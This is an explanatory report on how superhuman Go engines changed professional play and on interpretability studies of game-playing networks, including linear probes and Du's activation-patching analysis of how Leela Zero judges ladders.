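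The researchers applied this to about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, using Leela Zero to evaluate them. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points, but the median was only 1.7, so a minority of large mistakes accounts for much of the average. They split the games into three periods, divided by AlphaGo's match in March 2016 and the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. The gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's match but fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, though only in the first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, the curves for the earliest and latest periods overlap.

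Shin and colleagues attribute the delay to what players could see. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves, whereas Leela Zero and the tools built on it let players see the engine's reply to any move and its evaluation of the resulting position. Professionals who were doing military service without access to the engines did not improve.

A cheating case provided a check on the measure. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an engine during an online tournament game, as she confessed two months later. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 percentage points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 professional games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so the difference in averages came mainly from the absence of large mistakes in the game she played with the engine.

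In a larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored the quality of each move as 100 minus the gap, so a move that loses three percentage points scores 97. They scored novelty as 60 minus the number of the first move in a game that produced a position absent from all earlier games in the database, so a game that first does this at move 15 scores 45. Both quality and novelty rose after superhuman engines appeared, and novel moves tended to be better. The researchers concluded that engines had encouraged professionals to abandon traditional strategies and try new moves, and that this improved their decisions.

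### Better play or better memory?

A competitive Go player interpreted the same results very differently in a 2025 blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240. In this player's experience, those 60 moves are mostly joseki, standard corner or side sequences that players memorise, and leave perhaps five to ten real decisions. The player thinks professionals have memorised the sequences that engines play most often and play the rest of the game no better than before.

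The 2023 researchers tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. They reasoned that if it did, the improvement would disappear once a player departed from the engine's first choice or the game reached a new position, and would fade later in the opening. None of this happened, so they rejected the explanation.

The critic replies that these tests suit chess and not Go. Chess players memorise positions of the whole board, so a new position takes them beyond what they have memorised. Go players memorise local sequences, and in the opening the corners barely affect one another. About 99 per cent of games have reached a new position by move 21, because four familiar corners can combine in so many ways. In one of the critic's practice games, the position was new from move 7, yet at move 36 both players were still following sequences they knew. Departing from the engine's first choice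 also proves little, because opening positions often have more than ten moves of nearly equal value, and professionals know the replies to most of them.

This is a good objection to the tests, but it doesn't establish that memory explains the whole improvement. The other evidence from the 2020 study fits both explanations. The results for players in military service show that access to engines mattered, which both explanations predict. The delay until Leela Zero's release also fits both, since players need an engine that answers every deviation to memorise a sequence and its refutations.

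The critic's best evidence is the lack of any visible gain from move 51 to move 140. Players who understood the engines' ideas should have been able to use some of them in the middle of the game. But the critic describes a flaw in the measure. On the critic's computer, an engine gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning on an empty board with a komi of 7.5, and 44 per cent with a komi of 6.5. A single point of score therefore changes the chance of winning by 16 percentage points when the game is even, but hardly changes it when one side is far ahead.

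The critic considers this harmless when comparing moves from the same stage of the game, but that is true only if games before and after 2017 were equally close at that stage. If better openings now keep games closer, a one-point mistake at move 100 lowers the win rate more than it used to, so the measure could hide a real improvement in the middle game. The overlapping curves are therefore weaker evidence of stagnation than they seem.

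A fairer test would measure loss in points, use only positions where the game is still close, and sort moves by whether the surrounding corner or side matches an earlier game, regardless of the rest of the board. Memory would be enough to explain the same professionals' improvement if it appeared only in familiar local patterns, but not if it also appeared in unfamiliar ones.

Cerioli and colleagues counted moves in professional games since 2016 that lost more than three points while the game was still open. There were almost none in the first 40 moves, about 5 to 10 per cent between moves 80 and 150, and close to 15 per cent around moves 170 to 190. The critic is right that the large mistakes come late. But there are no matching figures for the years before 2016, so these can't show whether late mistakes have become rarer. The evidence that openings have improved is solid, but the data don't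 establish that nothing else has.

### A measure of tension

Win rate and novelty apply to single moves, but Cerioli and colleagues wanted to compare whole positions, in particular how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They call this dependence strategic tension. A strong player can settle each fight before starting the next, or leave several open at once so that one move affects them all.

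The researchers begin with KataGo's ownership map, which in their version runs from −1 for a point that White will certainly control to +1 for one that Black will. They use the map and the stones to identify two kinds of parts in the position, groups of connected stones and contested zones. A contested zone is a patch of at least two adjacent empty points whose ownership is uncertain, meaning that its absolute value is between 0.05 and 0.75. They split a large patch where its ownership values differ too much.

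Next they add a stone for the side to move on a random empty point, run KataGo again, and record how much the ownership shifts around each group and within each zone. They do this with five different stones. If the stones that strengthen Black's hold on one area also shift ownership in another, the two areas depend on each other.

The strength of the link between two parts is

w = e^(−d/L) · |average of Δ₁Δ₂| · √(E₁E₂) / 19

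where

- d is the shortest distance between the parts, counted along the lines of the board;
- L is √(m/π), with m the number of legal moves, so links reach less far as the board fills up;
- Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts in ownership caused by an added stone;
- E₁ and E₂ are weights. Between two groups, each weight is one divided by the group's liberties, so weak groups count for more. Between a group and a zone, the weights are the group's liberties and the square of the zone's size divided by 19. Zones have no direct links to each other.

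The distance factor for two areas ten lines apart is 0.36 with 300 legal moves and 0.17 with 100. The average of the products distinguishes connected areas from unrelated ones. If one added stone shifts the first area by +0.3 and the second by +0.2, and another stone shifts them by −0.3 and −0.2, both products are 0.06, and so is their average. If the second area had shifted by +0.2 both times, the products would be 0.06 and −0.06, so their average, and therefore the measured link, would be zero.

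The links form a matrix, a table of numbers with one row and one column for each part. The measure of tension is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which a disturbance grows at each step as it keeps passing along the links. Two parts joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w. Adding a separate pair with the same link leaves the tension at w, because neither fight affects the other. Three parts all joined to one another by links of strength w have a tension of 2w. Tension has no natural unit, so it is useful only for comparisons. Changing the thresholds or the range of the links changed the level of tension but not the shape of its rise and fall during a game.

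### Who plays the tensest games?

In every set of games, tension rose through the opening, peaked in the middle game and fell as groups became settled. Random legal moves produced the highest tension for most of the game, because they leave weak stones all over the board. Games from computer Go tournaments had the next highest tension, and exceeded the random games from about move 130. Leela Zero's games with 200 visits had slightly more tension than professional games from 2016 onwards, which had consistently more than professional games from 2000 to 2015.

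High tension therefore doesn't indicate skill. Play by beginners at 18 kyu, close to the bottom of the amateur scale, had far more tension than random play. Tension fell steadily as players improved, dropped below the random level at around 10 kyu, and approached the professional level among the strongest amateurs. To separate these cases, the researchers also looked at the distance between consecutive moves and the number of captured stones. Beginners play close to the previous move and lose many stones, while random moves land far apart. Professionals and engines of equal strength have similar values on these measures, distinct from those of beginners and random play.

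The tournament games are a poor guide to how a strong engine plays, because their programs ranged from amateur to superhuman strength and mismatches raise tension. When the researchers paired KataGo at 1,000 visits with KataGo at 2, the stronger side won by an average of 58 points and the tension was very high. Tournament games were still tenser than professional games with similar final margins, between 15 and 35 points, but a similar margin doesn't guarantee a similar difference in strength. The difference in tension is small in the fairer comparison, between professionals and Leela Zero playing itself.

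Cerioli and colleagues attribute the tournament engines' high tension to search, which they believe coordinates distant stones. As evidence, they generated artificial games that matched the engines' stone spacing, distance from the edge and frequency of contact with other stones, but otherwise chose moves at random. These games had the lowest tension of all the artificial sets. The experiment rules out spacing as the explanation, but it can't show whether search or knowledge of Go matters, because the artificial player had neither. In KataGo's games against itself, tension fell rather than rose as the visits increased from 10 to 1,000.

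The study tracked tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, in four-year groups of about 150 games. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, started to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. The researchers see the influence of engines throughout, and note that early search programs such as Crazy Stone appeared shortly before the rise began.

Engines plausibly caused the rise in tension after 2016. Professionals were training with them, and general improvement can't explain the rise, since stronger players usually have lower tension. For the earlier years, the only evidence is the timing. No program had yet beaten a top professional, and it is unclear why professionals would have imitated weaker players. The average could also have risen because the mix of tournaments and players changed. Whatever began after 2008 may have continued after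 AlphaGo, in which case engines caused only part of the total rise.

Professionals have not copied the habits of the tournament engines. Since 2016, they have tended to play a little nearer to the last stone, stay farther from the edge and touch enemy stones more often, while the tournament engines do the opposite in all three respects. Professionals have become more like the engines mainly because more stones are captured in professional games.

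### When an engine is the judge

All these comparisons rely on an engine to evaluate human moves, which works well when the engine is much stronger than the player. A professional's move that loses ten points according to KataGo is very probably a mistake. The method is much less useful for evaluating the engines themselves. If KataGo evaluates its own moves under the settings it used to choose them, it will find almost no errors, because the move it rates best is usually the move it played.

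Using a different engine as judge helps only partly. Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's ownership maps against Leela Zero. Leela Zero has no ownership output, so they had it play out each of 50 positions 200 times and averaged the results. The correlations were mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, so a quirk of KataGo's ownership output is unlikely to explain the results. But both engines learned by self-play with similar networks, and they could misjudge the same position in the same way.

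The ownership map also describes how engines would finish the game. Two professionals may worry for 50 moves about a group that KataGo already predicts will live. The position then gets a low tension score even though it is difficult for the players, because the score measures how much is unsettled for KataGo, which may differ from how much a human has to keep in mind.

Whether engines or professionals make more large errors depends on which positions are counted. Judged by KataGo at 1,000 visits, tournament engines lost more than three points on 21 per cent of their moves and professionals on 5 per cent. Engines that are winning often give points away, and engines that are losing play on where a professional would resign. When the researchers counted only the moves played before either side's chance of winning first passed 90 per cent, the rates fell to 2.1 per cent for the engines and 4.4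 per cent for the professionals.

The second comparison isn't quite fair either. The engines' games were usually decided early, so the engine moves left in the comparison come disproportionately from the opening, where professionals also make few mistakes. Cerioli and colleagues add that KataGo's evaluations may be biased towards engines that share its design. The engines probably make fewer errors in close positions, but the factor of two is unreliable.

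### Two stones in 2026

A match needs no separate judge, because the rules of Go decide who wins. Shin Jinseo played a two-stone handicap match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, the handicap was worth about 18.5 points and gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start. He had five hours per game plus overtime, and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Before the match, he said beating an engine in an even game was currently impossible.

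He lost the first game. His estimated chance of winning had been above 99 per cent before an error in the lower right corner, and he resigned after 245 moves. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and nearly five hours, and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

The second game supports both sides of the argument about memory. KataGo opened with one of the long corner sequences that engines have introduced since AlphaGo. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, by which time a quarter of the board was settled. No one works out such a sequence from scratch during a game. But at move 102, in a fight in the centre that no memorized sequence covered, he abandoned his plan of avoiding complications and cut a large white group in two, which secured his advantage. He said afterwards that he had checked the clock and would not have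 made the cut if he had been short of time.

The final margins roughly indicate the gap in points. KataGo recovered about 14 of the 18.5 points in the second game and about 7 in the third. Shin played 145 and 110 moves in those games, so his average net loss was a tenth of a point per move or less. Such small losses add up to a gap that no human can close in an even game. However, these figures come from the two games Shin won, and in the first game he lost the whole advantage.

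Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin's real chance in each game were only one in three, he would still win at least two out of three about a quarter of the time. KataGo might also have won more often with several minutes per move. But the match does suggest that the 99 per cent estimate was wrong as a forecast for this pairing, because a player with a 99 per cent chance in every game would lose at least one of three only about 3 per cent of the time. The estimate is for a game between two players of KataGo's strength, and after the opening stones only KataGo was playing at that level.

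The handicap also measures the gap only in the kind of game Shin chose to play. Other people have beaten superhuman engines without a handicap by building ring-shaped groups that the engines misjudge.

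## Do the networks represent the concepts that human players use?

Go players discuss their games in terms such as atari, eye, wall and territory. AlphaGo Zero's training used none of these terms, only board positions, search visit counts and game results. Its network may still have learned to compute something that corresponds to them. Researchers usually look for this with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

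A probe is a simple formula that an experimenter fits to a network's activations after training has finished. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether one layer of a Go network carries information about atari. They take several thousand positions from real games, run the network once on each, and save that layer's activations. An ordinary program then labels each position 1 if any group on the board has exactly one liberty, and 0 otherwise. The experimenter fits

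p = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b)

where

- z₁ to zₙ are the layer's activations for one position;
- w₁ to wₙ are weights, which stay the same for all positions;
- b is a constant;
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- p is the estimated probability that the label is 1.

Fitting adjusts only the formula's weights and constant and leaves the network unchanged. The experimenter then tests the formula on new positions, preferably from other games, because neighbouring positions in the same game share most of their stones.

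A layer of AlphaGo Zero has 92,416 activations, but this example uses only three. Suppose the fitted weights are 2, −1.5 and 0.1, and b is −1. A position with activations 1.5, 0.2 and 0.8 gives a sum of 1.78 and a probability of 0.86, so the probe predicts an atari. A position with activations 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 gives a sum of −1.7 and a probability of 0.15, so the probe predicts no atari. If the probe's predictions are usually right on new positions, the concept can be read from the layer.

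The formula is deliberately simple because a more flexible one could learn to count liberties by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. The stones already determine which groups are in atari, so a layer can only rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A weighted sum of the raw stones detects atari poorly because a black stone on a given point always contributes the same amount, whether or not it fills a white group's last liberty.

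Atari is easy to label because it depends only on counting liberties, but *sente* is harder. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) defines sente as a move that the opponent must answer locally to prevent a follow-up that causes a substantial loss. An atari on one unimportant stone may not be sente if the opponent has a bigger move elsewhere. No short program can determine this, so people have to supply the labels.

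### Go terms in 10,000 annotated games

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from human comments. Until 2016, members of the Go Teaching Ladder could submit their games to stronger volunteers, who annotated them move by move. The researchers collected 10,000 of these games and focused on the 9,524 played on full-sized boards. Those games had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

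The researchers recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms each comment contained, and did the same for 60 control words. Half of the control words were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white", and the other half were ordinary words about as frequent as the Go terms, such as "hope" and "question". The researchers also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, walls and ladder moves directly on the board. A wall, for example, was any straight line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour.

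Tomlin and colleagues probed two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at 1 kyu, a solid amateur level. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by self-play, similarly to AlphaGo Zero, and was far stronger. They fitted a separate probe for each term at each layer, counting the raw board as a layer, and reported the best layer's score.

The score is the probability that the probe gives a higher estimate to a random position whose comment contains the term than to a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

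| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | Opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Wall | Stones in a row | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
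| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Territory | Controlled empty space | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

All 30 terms averaged 0.68 for the imitation network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo. The four rule-based patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98. As a group, the Go terms were clearly more predictable than the control words, and more predictable from the imitation network than from an untrained network of the same design.

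The low scores probably reflect the comments more than the networks. The probe has to predict when a person will mention a concept, rather than just detect it. Annotators often don't mention an atari or an eye because the players can see it, and they often discuss things that never happened in the game. The imitation network's input sorts the stones by number of liberties, which comes close to marking every atari, yet the word "atari" scores only 0.69.

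The high scores also call for caution. *Fuseki* means the opening, so the number of stones on the board should largely predict it. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, and "pincer" was the only Go term that scored higher in ELF OpenGo. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such control words tend to occur alongside particular Go concepts.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, and the terms from comments in the later ones. In ELF OpenGo, most terms peaked in the middle to late layers and became harder to read at the very end. The researchers conclude that comments describe abstract patterns, which the network computes late. But annotators also spend much of their time discussing which move to play, and the later layers are closest to the policy output, so "pincer" may be readable there only because the network is about to recommend one.

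The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, despite the large difference in playing strength. What makes ELF OpenGo stronger barely affects how well these terms can be read from it. Its advantage on "ko" and "eye" may come from its different input rather than its greater strength.

### A territory map that nobody asked for

A channel has the shape of the board, so a researcher can also examine it without labels by displaying it as a picture. Wu did this in December 2017, before he built KataGo, with a network he had trained only to predict the next move in human games. The network used an early form of global pooling to summarise 16 channels across the whole board, and Wu looked at all 16 on various positions.

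One channel was active in areas that the side to move controlled, and another in areas that the opponent controlled. In one position the resulting map correctly showed a white group as dead. Other channels marked ko fights, unfinished borders or areas where a move was urgent. Five were active near the most recent moves in ways that Wu couldn't explain.

Unlike KataGo, the 2017 network was not trained to predict ownership and had no information about who won. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, Wu argues that AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both policy and value partly because learning to predict moves already produces much of what a network needs to estimate the winner.

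Wu judged the resemblance by eye, so there is no error rate, but he described all 16 channels, not just the ones that looked familiar. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) has similar pictures from a Go transformer, which show the points the network draws on most when it processes a chosen point. One picture highlights white stones that survive to the end of the game, another highlights the unsettled centre, and a third highlights a distant ladder breaker. These three examples come from two selected games, which is too few to show how often the highlighted points would fail to match a human concept.

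### When the label is wrong

A probe can also miss a concept because the experimenter has labelled the wrong thing. Wu expects Leela Zero to track something subtler than the literal number of liberties. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must connect a stone before safely filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves, so strong players count three "fighting liberties". A ko can make this count uncertain. A probe for literal liberties might do poorly on a network that had learned the more useful count.

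This kind of failure occurred with a network trained on sequences of moves from the board game Othello. The network appeared to store the board in a form that linear probes couldn't read. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that linear probes worked after the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues more generally that networks often capture real regularities in a form that doesn't match the natural variables of the subject.

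### When chess concepts appear in training

Tomlin and colleagues examined finished networks, while *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) followed a network through a million training steps. AlphaZero applied the methods of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi as well as Go, and the study used the chess version. Many of the concepts in the study came from the hand-written evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for features such as mobility and king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own and took test positions from human games.

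A probe's r² is 1 if it predicts a concept's score perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 in the second half of the network, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. For many other concepts, r² began to improve at around 32,000 steps.

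AlphaZero's opening play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, its policy gave all first moves roughly equal probability. It came to favour standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. For instance, the total probability it gave the four most common replies to White's king's pawn opening rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik studied 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued pieces better in complex positions, and that the version at 64,000 steps was mainly better at judging king safety. The researchers had also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from Stockfish's scores, and found that the scores for pieces became useful at 16,000 steps and those for king safety, threats and mobility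 from 32,000.

The agreement between the probes, the openings and Kramnik's judgement makes it unlikely that the probes were only picking up noise, and a second training run gave similar probe results. But almost everything improved within the same short period, so the timing can't link a particular concept to a particular change in play. The comparison with the value output used concept scores computed from the board, so it shows that the value agrees with those scores, but not that the network uses them to calculate the value.

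Probes for threats and for differences in piece numbers worked best in early layers and much worse in later ones, so probing only the last layer would have missed these concepts. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses the concepts as intermediate results and then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form.

### From readable to used

A good probe score has several possible explanations, and each control removes one of them.

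- **The raw board.** If a probe does equally well on the input, the network's layers have made the concept no easier to read.
- **An untrained network.** Random layers already combine the stones in thousands of ways, and a probe may find some of those combinations useful. The effect of training is the improvement over this baseline.
- **Shuffled labels.** With tens of thousands of weights, a probe can fit pure noise in the positions used for fitting. If it also scores well on new positions with meaningless labels, the test itself is faulty. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as targets for the same purpose.
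- **Simple board features.** A probe that receives only the number of stones and the move number shows how much of a score such as that of *fuseki* comes from the stage of the game.

A concept can pass all these controls without affecting the engine's moves. The probe may be detecting something else that usually accompanies atari, such as close contact between opposing groups. Or the network may compute atari but not use it to choose a given move. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to change something and see whether the output changes.

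Wu's ko channel shows why changing the board isn't enough to establish that a channel guides the policy. After a ko capture, the channel became active and the policy suggested a threat far away. In positions without a ko, the policy no longer suggested such threats. This is consistent with the channel guiding the policy, but the positions also differed in other ways, and another channel could have been responsible. McGrath and colleagues give an example from chess in which a queen cannot move without exposing its king to check, so an experimenter who moves the queen to remove the threat to it creates a different threat.

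Researchers can instead change the activations that the probe reads and leave the board alone. If the policy then changes as expected for that concept, the network was using something in those activations. But the edit may create a combination of activations that no real position produces and make the output meaningless. Activation patching limits this risk by copying the replacement values from another real position.

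### Probes beside behaviour in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) combined probes with tests of play to study AlphaZero-style engines that play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Hex has well-known patterns that guarantee a connection. In the simplest, the bridge, two stones share two empty neighbouring cells, so if the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other.

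For each of nine such concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They measured selectivity, which is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on rearranged ones. If a probe is right on 95 per cent of the real boards and 75 per cent of the rearranged ones, its selectivity is 20 points. Probes detected two ladder patterns easily but with low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suspect the selectivity was low because those patterns lie along the edge and have few possible arrangements.

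To test the engine's play, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the engine wins if it responds correctly to the pattern and loses if it doesn't. By the end of training, the engine could use all the patterns that help a player connect. But in about a quarter of the tests it still wasted moves on dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them. The researchers suggest that the engine gains nothing by avoiding such moves when they don't change the winner.

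The engine's play improved before the probes' accuracy did, because early in training the search overrode the policy and found the correct replies. The concepts became readable from the network's activations only after the network had learned to imitate the search. An engine can therefore play in line with a concept before probes can read that concept from its network.

A bridge was most readable in the final layers when it would win the game at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful only in the longer term. This difference bears on Tomlin and colleagues' results. The shape was the same in both cases, so its complexity can't explain why the layers differed. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the final layers hold what matters for the next move, or that a pattern connected to the edges takes more layers to recognise.

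The probes and the engine's play both improved during training, but the researchers did not edit any activations. They acknowledge they haven't shown that failing to recognise a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake there. All their winning tests also required the engine to stop an opponent who was about to connect, so a general habit of blocking could account for part of its success.

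### Interventions since 2025

Recent studies have mostly used chess networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) introduces a test with unfamiliar positions. The transformer it examines plays without search, at a rating of 2,750 in ordinary chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. If a probe can detect a concept in the network only during ordinary chess, it may have found a summary of familiar positions rather than the concept itself.

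*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) turns Stockfish's concepts into steering directions, which are patterns that an experimenter can add to the network's activations to push its choices one way or the other. The method works only if a concept's score varies between positions. Stockfish's endgame scores for the queen and for space were zero in every position, so they gave no direction to test.

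Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied Leela Chess Zero without starting from a list of human concepts. They approximated the main parts of its network with simpler layers in which only a few features are active at a time. They then traced how these features contributed to a move and intervened on them to check the account. In a case study, they found recognisable tactical considerations along the paths they traced. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the network uses such concepts, though a case study can't show how much of its play works this way.

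Ladders scored by far the lowest of the four board patterns in Tomlin and colleagues' probes. They are also the concept that researchers have traced to particular channels of Leela Zero's network by intervention.

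## How does a network judge a ladder without search?

Because a single ladder breaker can change which move is right, an experimenter can run the network on two boards that differ only by that stone and look for the activations that account for the difference. Haoxing Du did this with Leela Zero during an internship at Redwood Research and published the results in March 2023 as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*.

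Strong Go engines still misjudge ladders. Wang and colleagues list this as a known failure and note that it occurs even with thousands of visits per move. The forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released* quotes a test in which ELF OpenGo's makers tried their engine on 100 ladder positions at different stages of training. Its ladder play improved, got worse when they reduced the size of the training steps, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 visits to 6,400 helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training.

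Du chose Leela Zero because its input, unlike KataGo's, contains no ready-made ladder information. The engine's strongest network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels each and about 47 million trained parameters. The project stopped in 2021, so the network was two years old when Du's study appeared.

### Fifty pairs of boards

Du generated 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair show the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and to move, but one also has a white stone, the breaker, in the ladder's path. The pairs differ in the positions of the ladder and the breaker and in the number of ladder stones already played.

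Du ran the policy without search and recorded, for each board, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the move that continues the ladder. The average was −0.925 without a breaker (a probability of 39.7 per cent) and −3.375 with one (3.4 per cent). The gap of 2.45 means that the breaker makes the ladder move about 12 times less likely.

Because the logarithm measures ratios, a fall from 40 per cent to 20 counts as much as a fall from 4 per cent to 2. This choice of scale affects how large the later results look.

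### Swapping activations between boards

To find where the network handles the breaker, Du used activation patching:

1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save the activations.
2. Run it on the matching board without the breaker, but replace the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers compute the policy from this mixture, and record the log probability of the ladder move.

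The effect of the patch is

(patched − no breaker) / (breaker − no breaker)

where each term is a log probability of the ladder move. If the patch changes nothing, the log probability stays at −0.925 and the effect is 0. If the policy behaves exactly as though the breaker were on the board, the log probability falls to −3.375 and the effect is 100 per cent. A patch that lowers it to −2.15 has an effect of 50 per cent.

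These percentages are not shares of a fixed total. A reader of the study pointed out that a place with an effect of 100 per cent might not be the only relevant one, because other places could have positive and negative effects that cancel out.

Ordinary activation patching also can't show which route the information takes. Each residual block adds its output to the running grids, and every later block takes the sum as input, so a change to one block can reach the policy through any of the later ones. With three blocks there are eight routes from input to output, because information can pass through or skip each block. Path patching follows one route at a time. The experimenter changes what one block contributes to a particular later block, or directly to the output, and keeps the inputs to all the other blocks the same.

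This requires the grids to be a plain sum of contributions. In Leela Zero they are not quite, because the network sets all negative numbers to zero after each addition. Du therefore redefined a block's contribution as the full change between the grids before and after it, including this step, so that the contributions add up exactly. For example, if a number is 3 and the block adds −5, the network replaces the sum of −2 with 0, and the redefined contribution is −3.

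### One channel in the first five blocks

A first scan patched each of the 256 channels through the whole network. Thirteen channels had an effect below 0.1 per cent, and another 91 had an effect between 0.1 and 1 per cent. These 104 channels, about 40 per cent of the total, therefore have almost nothing to do with the breaker, but the other 152 might be involved.

Du narrowed the search by path patching between pairs of blocks. Of the blocks, numbered 0 to 39, the first five or so influenced the result far more than the others, through the blocks that read their output. Du then patched single channels in blocks 0 to 4 only. Channel 118 had an effect of 79.9 per cent, about five times that of the next highest, channel 244, at 15.7 per cent. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large, even though some channel will rank first in any scan of 256.

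On the average board, an effect of 79.9 per cent lowers the log probability of the ladder move by 0.799 × 2.45, or about 1.96, from −0.925 to −2.88. The move's probability falls from 39.7 per cent to about 5.6 per cent, close to the 3.4 per cent that the policy gives it when the breaker is really there. Measured in probability instead of log probability, the effect is about 94 per cent of the whole drop.

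The patch changes 1,805 of the about 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce, one for each of the 361 points in each of the first five blocks. The other channels in those blocks still hold values from a board without a breaker, and the original input still has no breaker, but the policy mostly follows channel 118.

Du copied activations only from the board with the breaker to the one without it. The result shows that channel 118 is nearly enough to make the policy treat the ladder as broken. The reverse patch would show whether the policy returns to the ladder move when channel 118 alone loses its record of a real breaker.

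### Too early to play out the ladder

Each convolutional layer moves information only one line, so each of Leela Zero's blocks, which has two such layers, moves it two lines. Ignoring the single layer before the first block, information about a breaker eight lines away needs four blocks to reach the ladder move. The minimum is also four blocks in one of Du's examples, and the activations of channel 118 differ sharply between the two boards by block 4. Du concludes that the network judges the ladder about as soon as the information can arrive.

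Four blocks leave little room for calculating the ladder move by move, because they contain only eight convolutional layers. A ladder takes four moves, two by each side, to advance one line up and one line across, so a chase over eight lines lasts 32 moves. A procedure that worked out one move per layer would cover only eight of them.

Du found a few channels whose activations, drawn as pictures, looked as if they were playing out the ladder, but these channels had no causal effect on the policy's judgement. Anyone relying on the pictures alone would probably have reported that the network simulates the chase. Du concludes that it uses simple heuristics and performs no internal search in this task, whereas *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a chess network considers future moves.

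In the forum discussion *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a player called moha suggests that a network could judge a ladder by comparing the nearest stones on neighbouring diagonals. If the first stone in the ladder's path belongs to the fleeing side, the ladder probably fails. The network would need some intermediate layers to carry information about the nearest stone along each diagonal. Some human players use a similar shortcut, the "rule of six", and check only a diagonal band six points wide for stones instead of reading the moves. Such rules can fail when several stones lie in the band.

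Du's results fit a rule of this kind but don't identify it. The judgement may also be incomplete at block 4. The patch replaces channel 118 over the whole board, including the points near the breaker, so some of the copied information may not have reached the ladder yet, and later blocks may finish the comparison. If the breaker is 14 lines away, later blocks must finish it, because five blocks move information only about ten lines. Patching channel 118 only at the points around the ladder move would show how much of the judgement has reached them.

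### What channel 118 leaves unexplained

Channel 118 apparently signals that a stone stands where it would break a ladder, but it does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the black stones so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the policy changed completely, while the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. Other parts of the network must detect the ladder and combine that information with the channel's signal, but Du did not trace them.

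It is also unclear how the network computes the signal. Du traced paths backwards from channel 118 and found 154 combinations of block and channel that help to form it: 41 in block 0, 58 in block 1, 37 in block 2 and 18 in block 3. Patching only the paths through these 154 had an effect of 31.5 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for the whole channel. More than half of the signal therefore depends on paths outside this set, even though the set includes 15 per cent of the combinations in those four blocks.

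Du did not attempt a full map of how the network judges ladders. Making one would have meant selecting from 10,240 combinations of block and channel, while the largest such map at the time, for the language model GPT-2, involved selecting from 156 parts.

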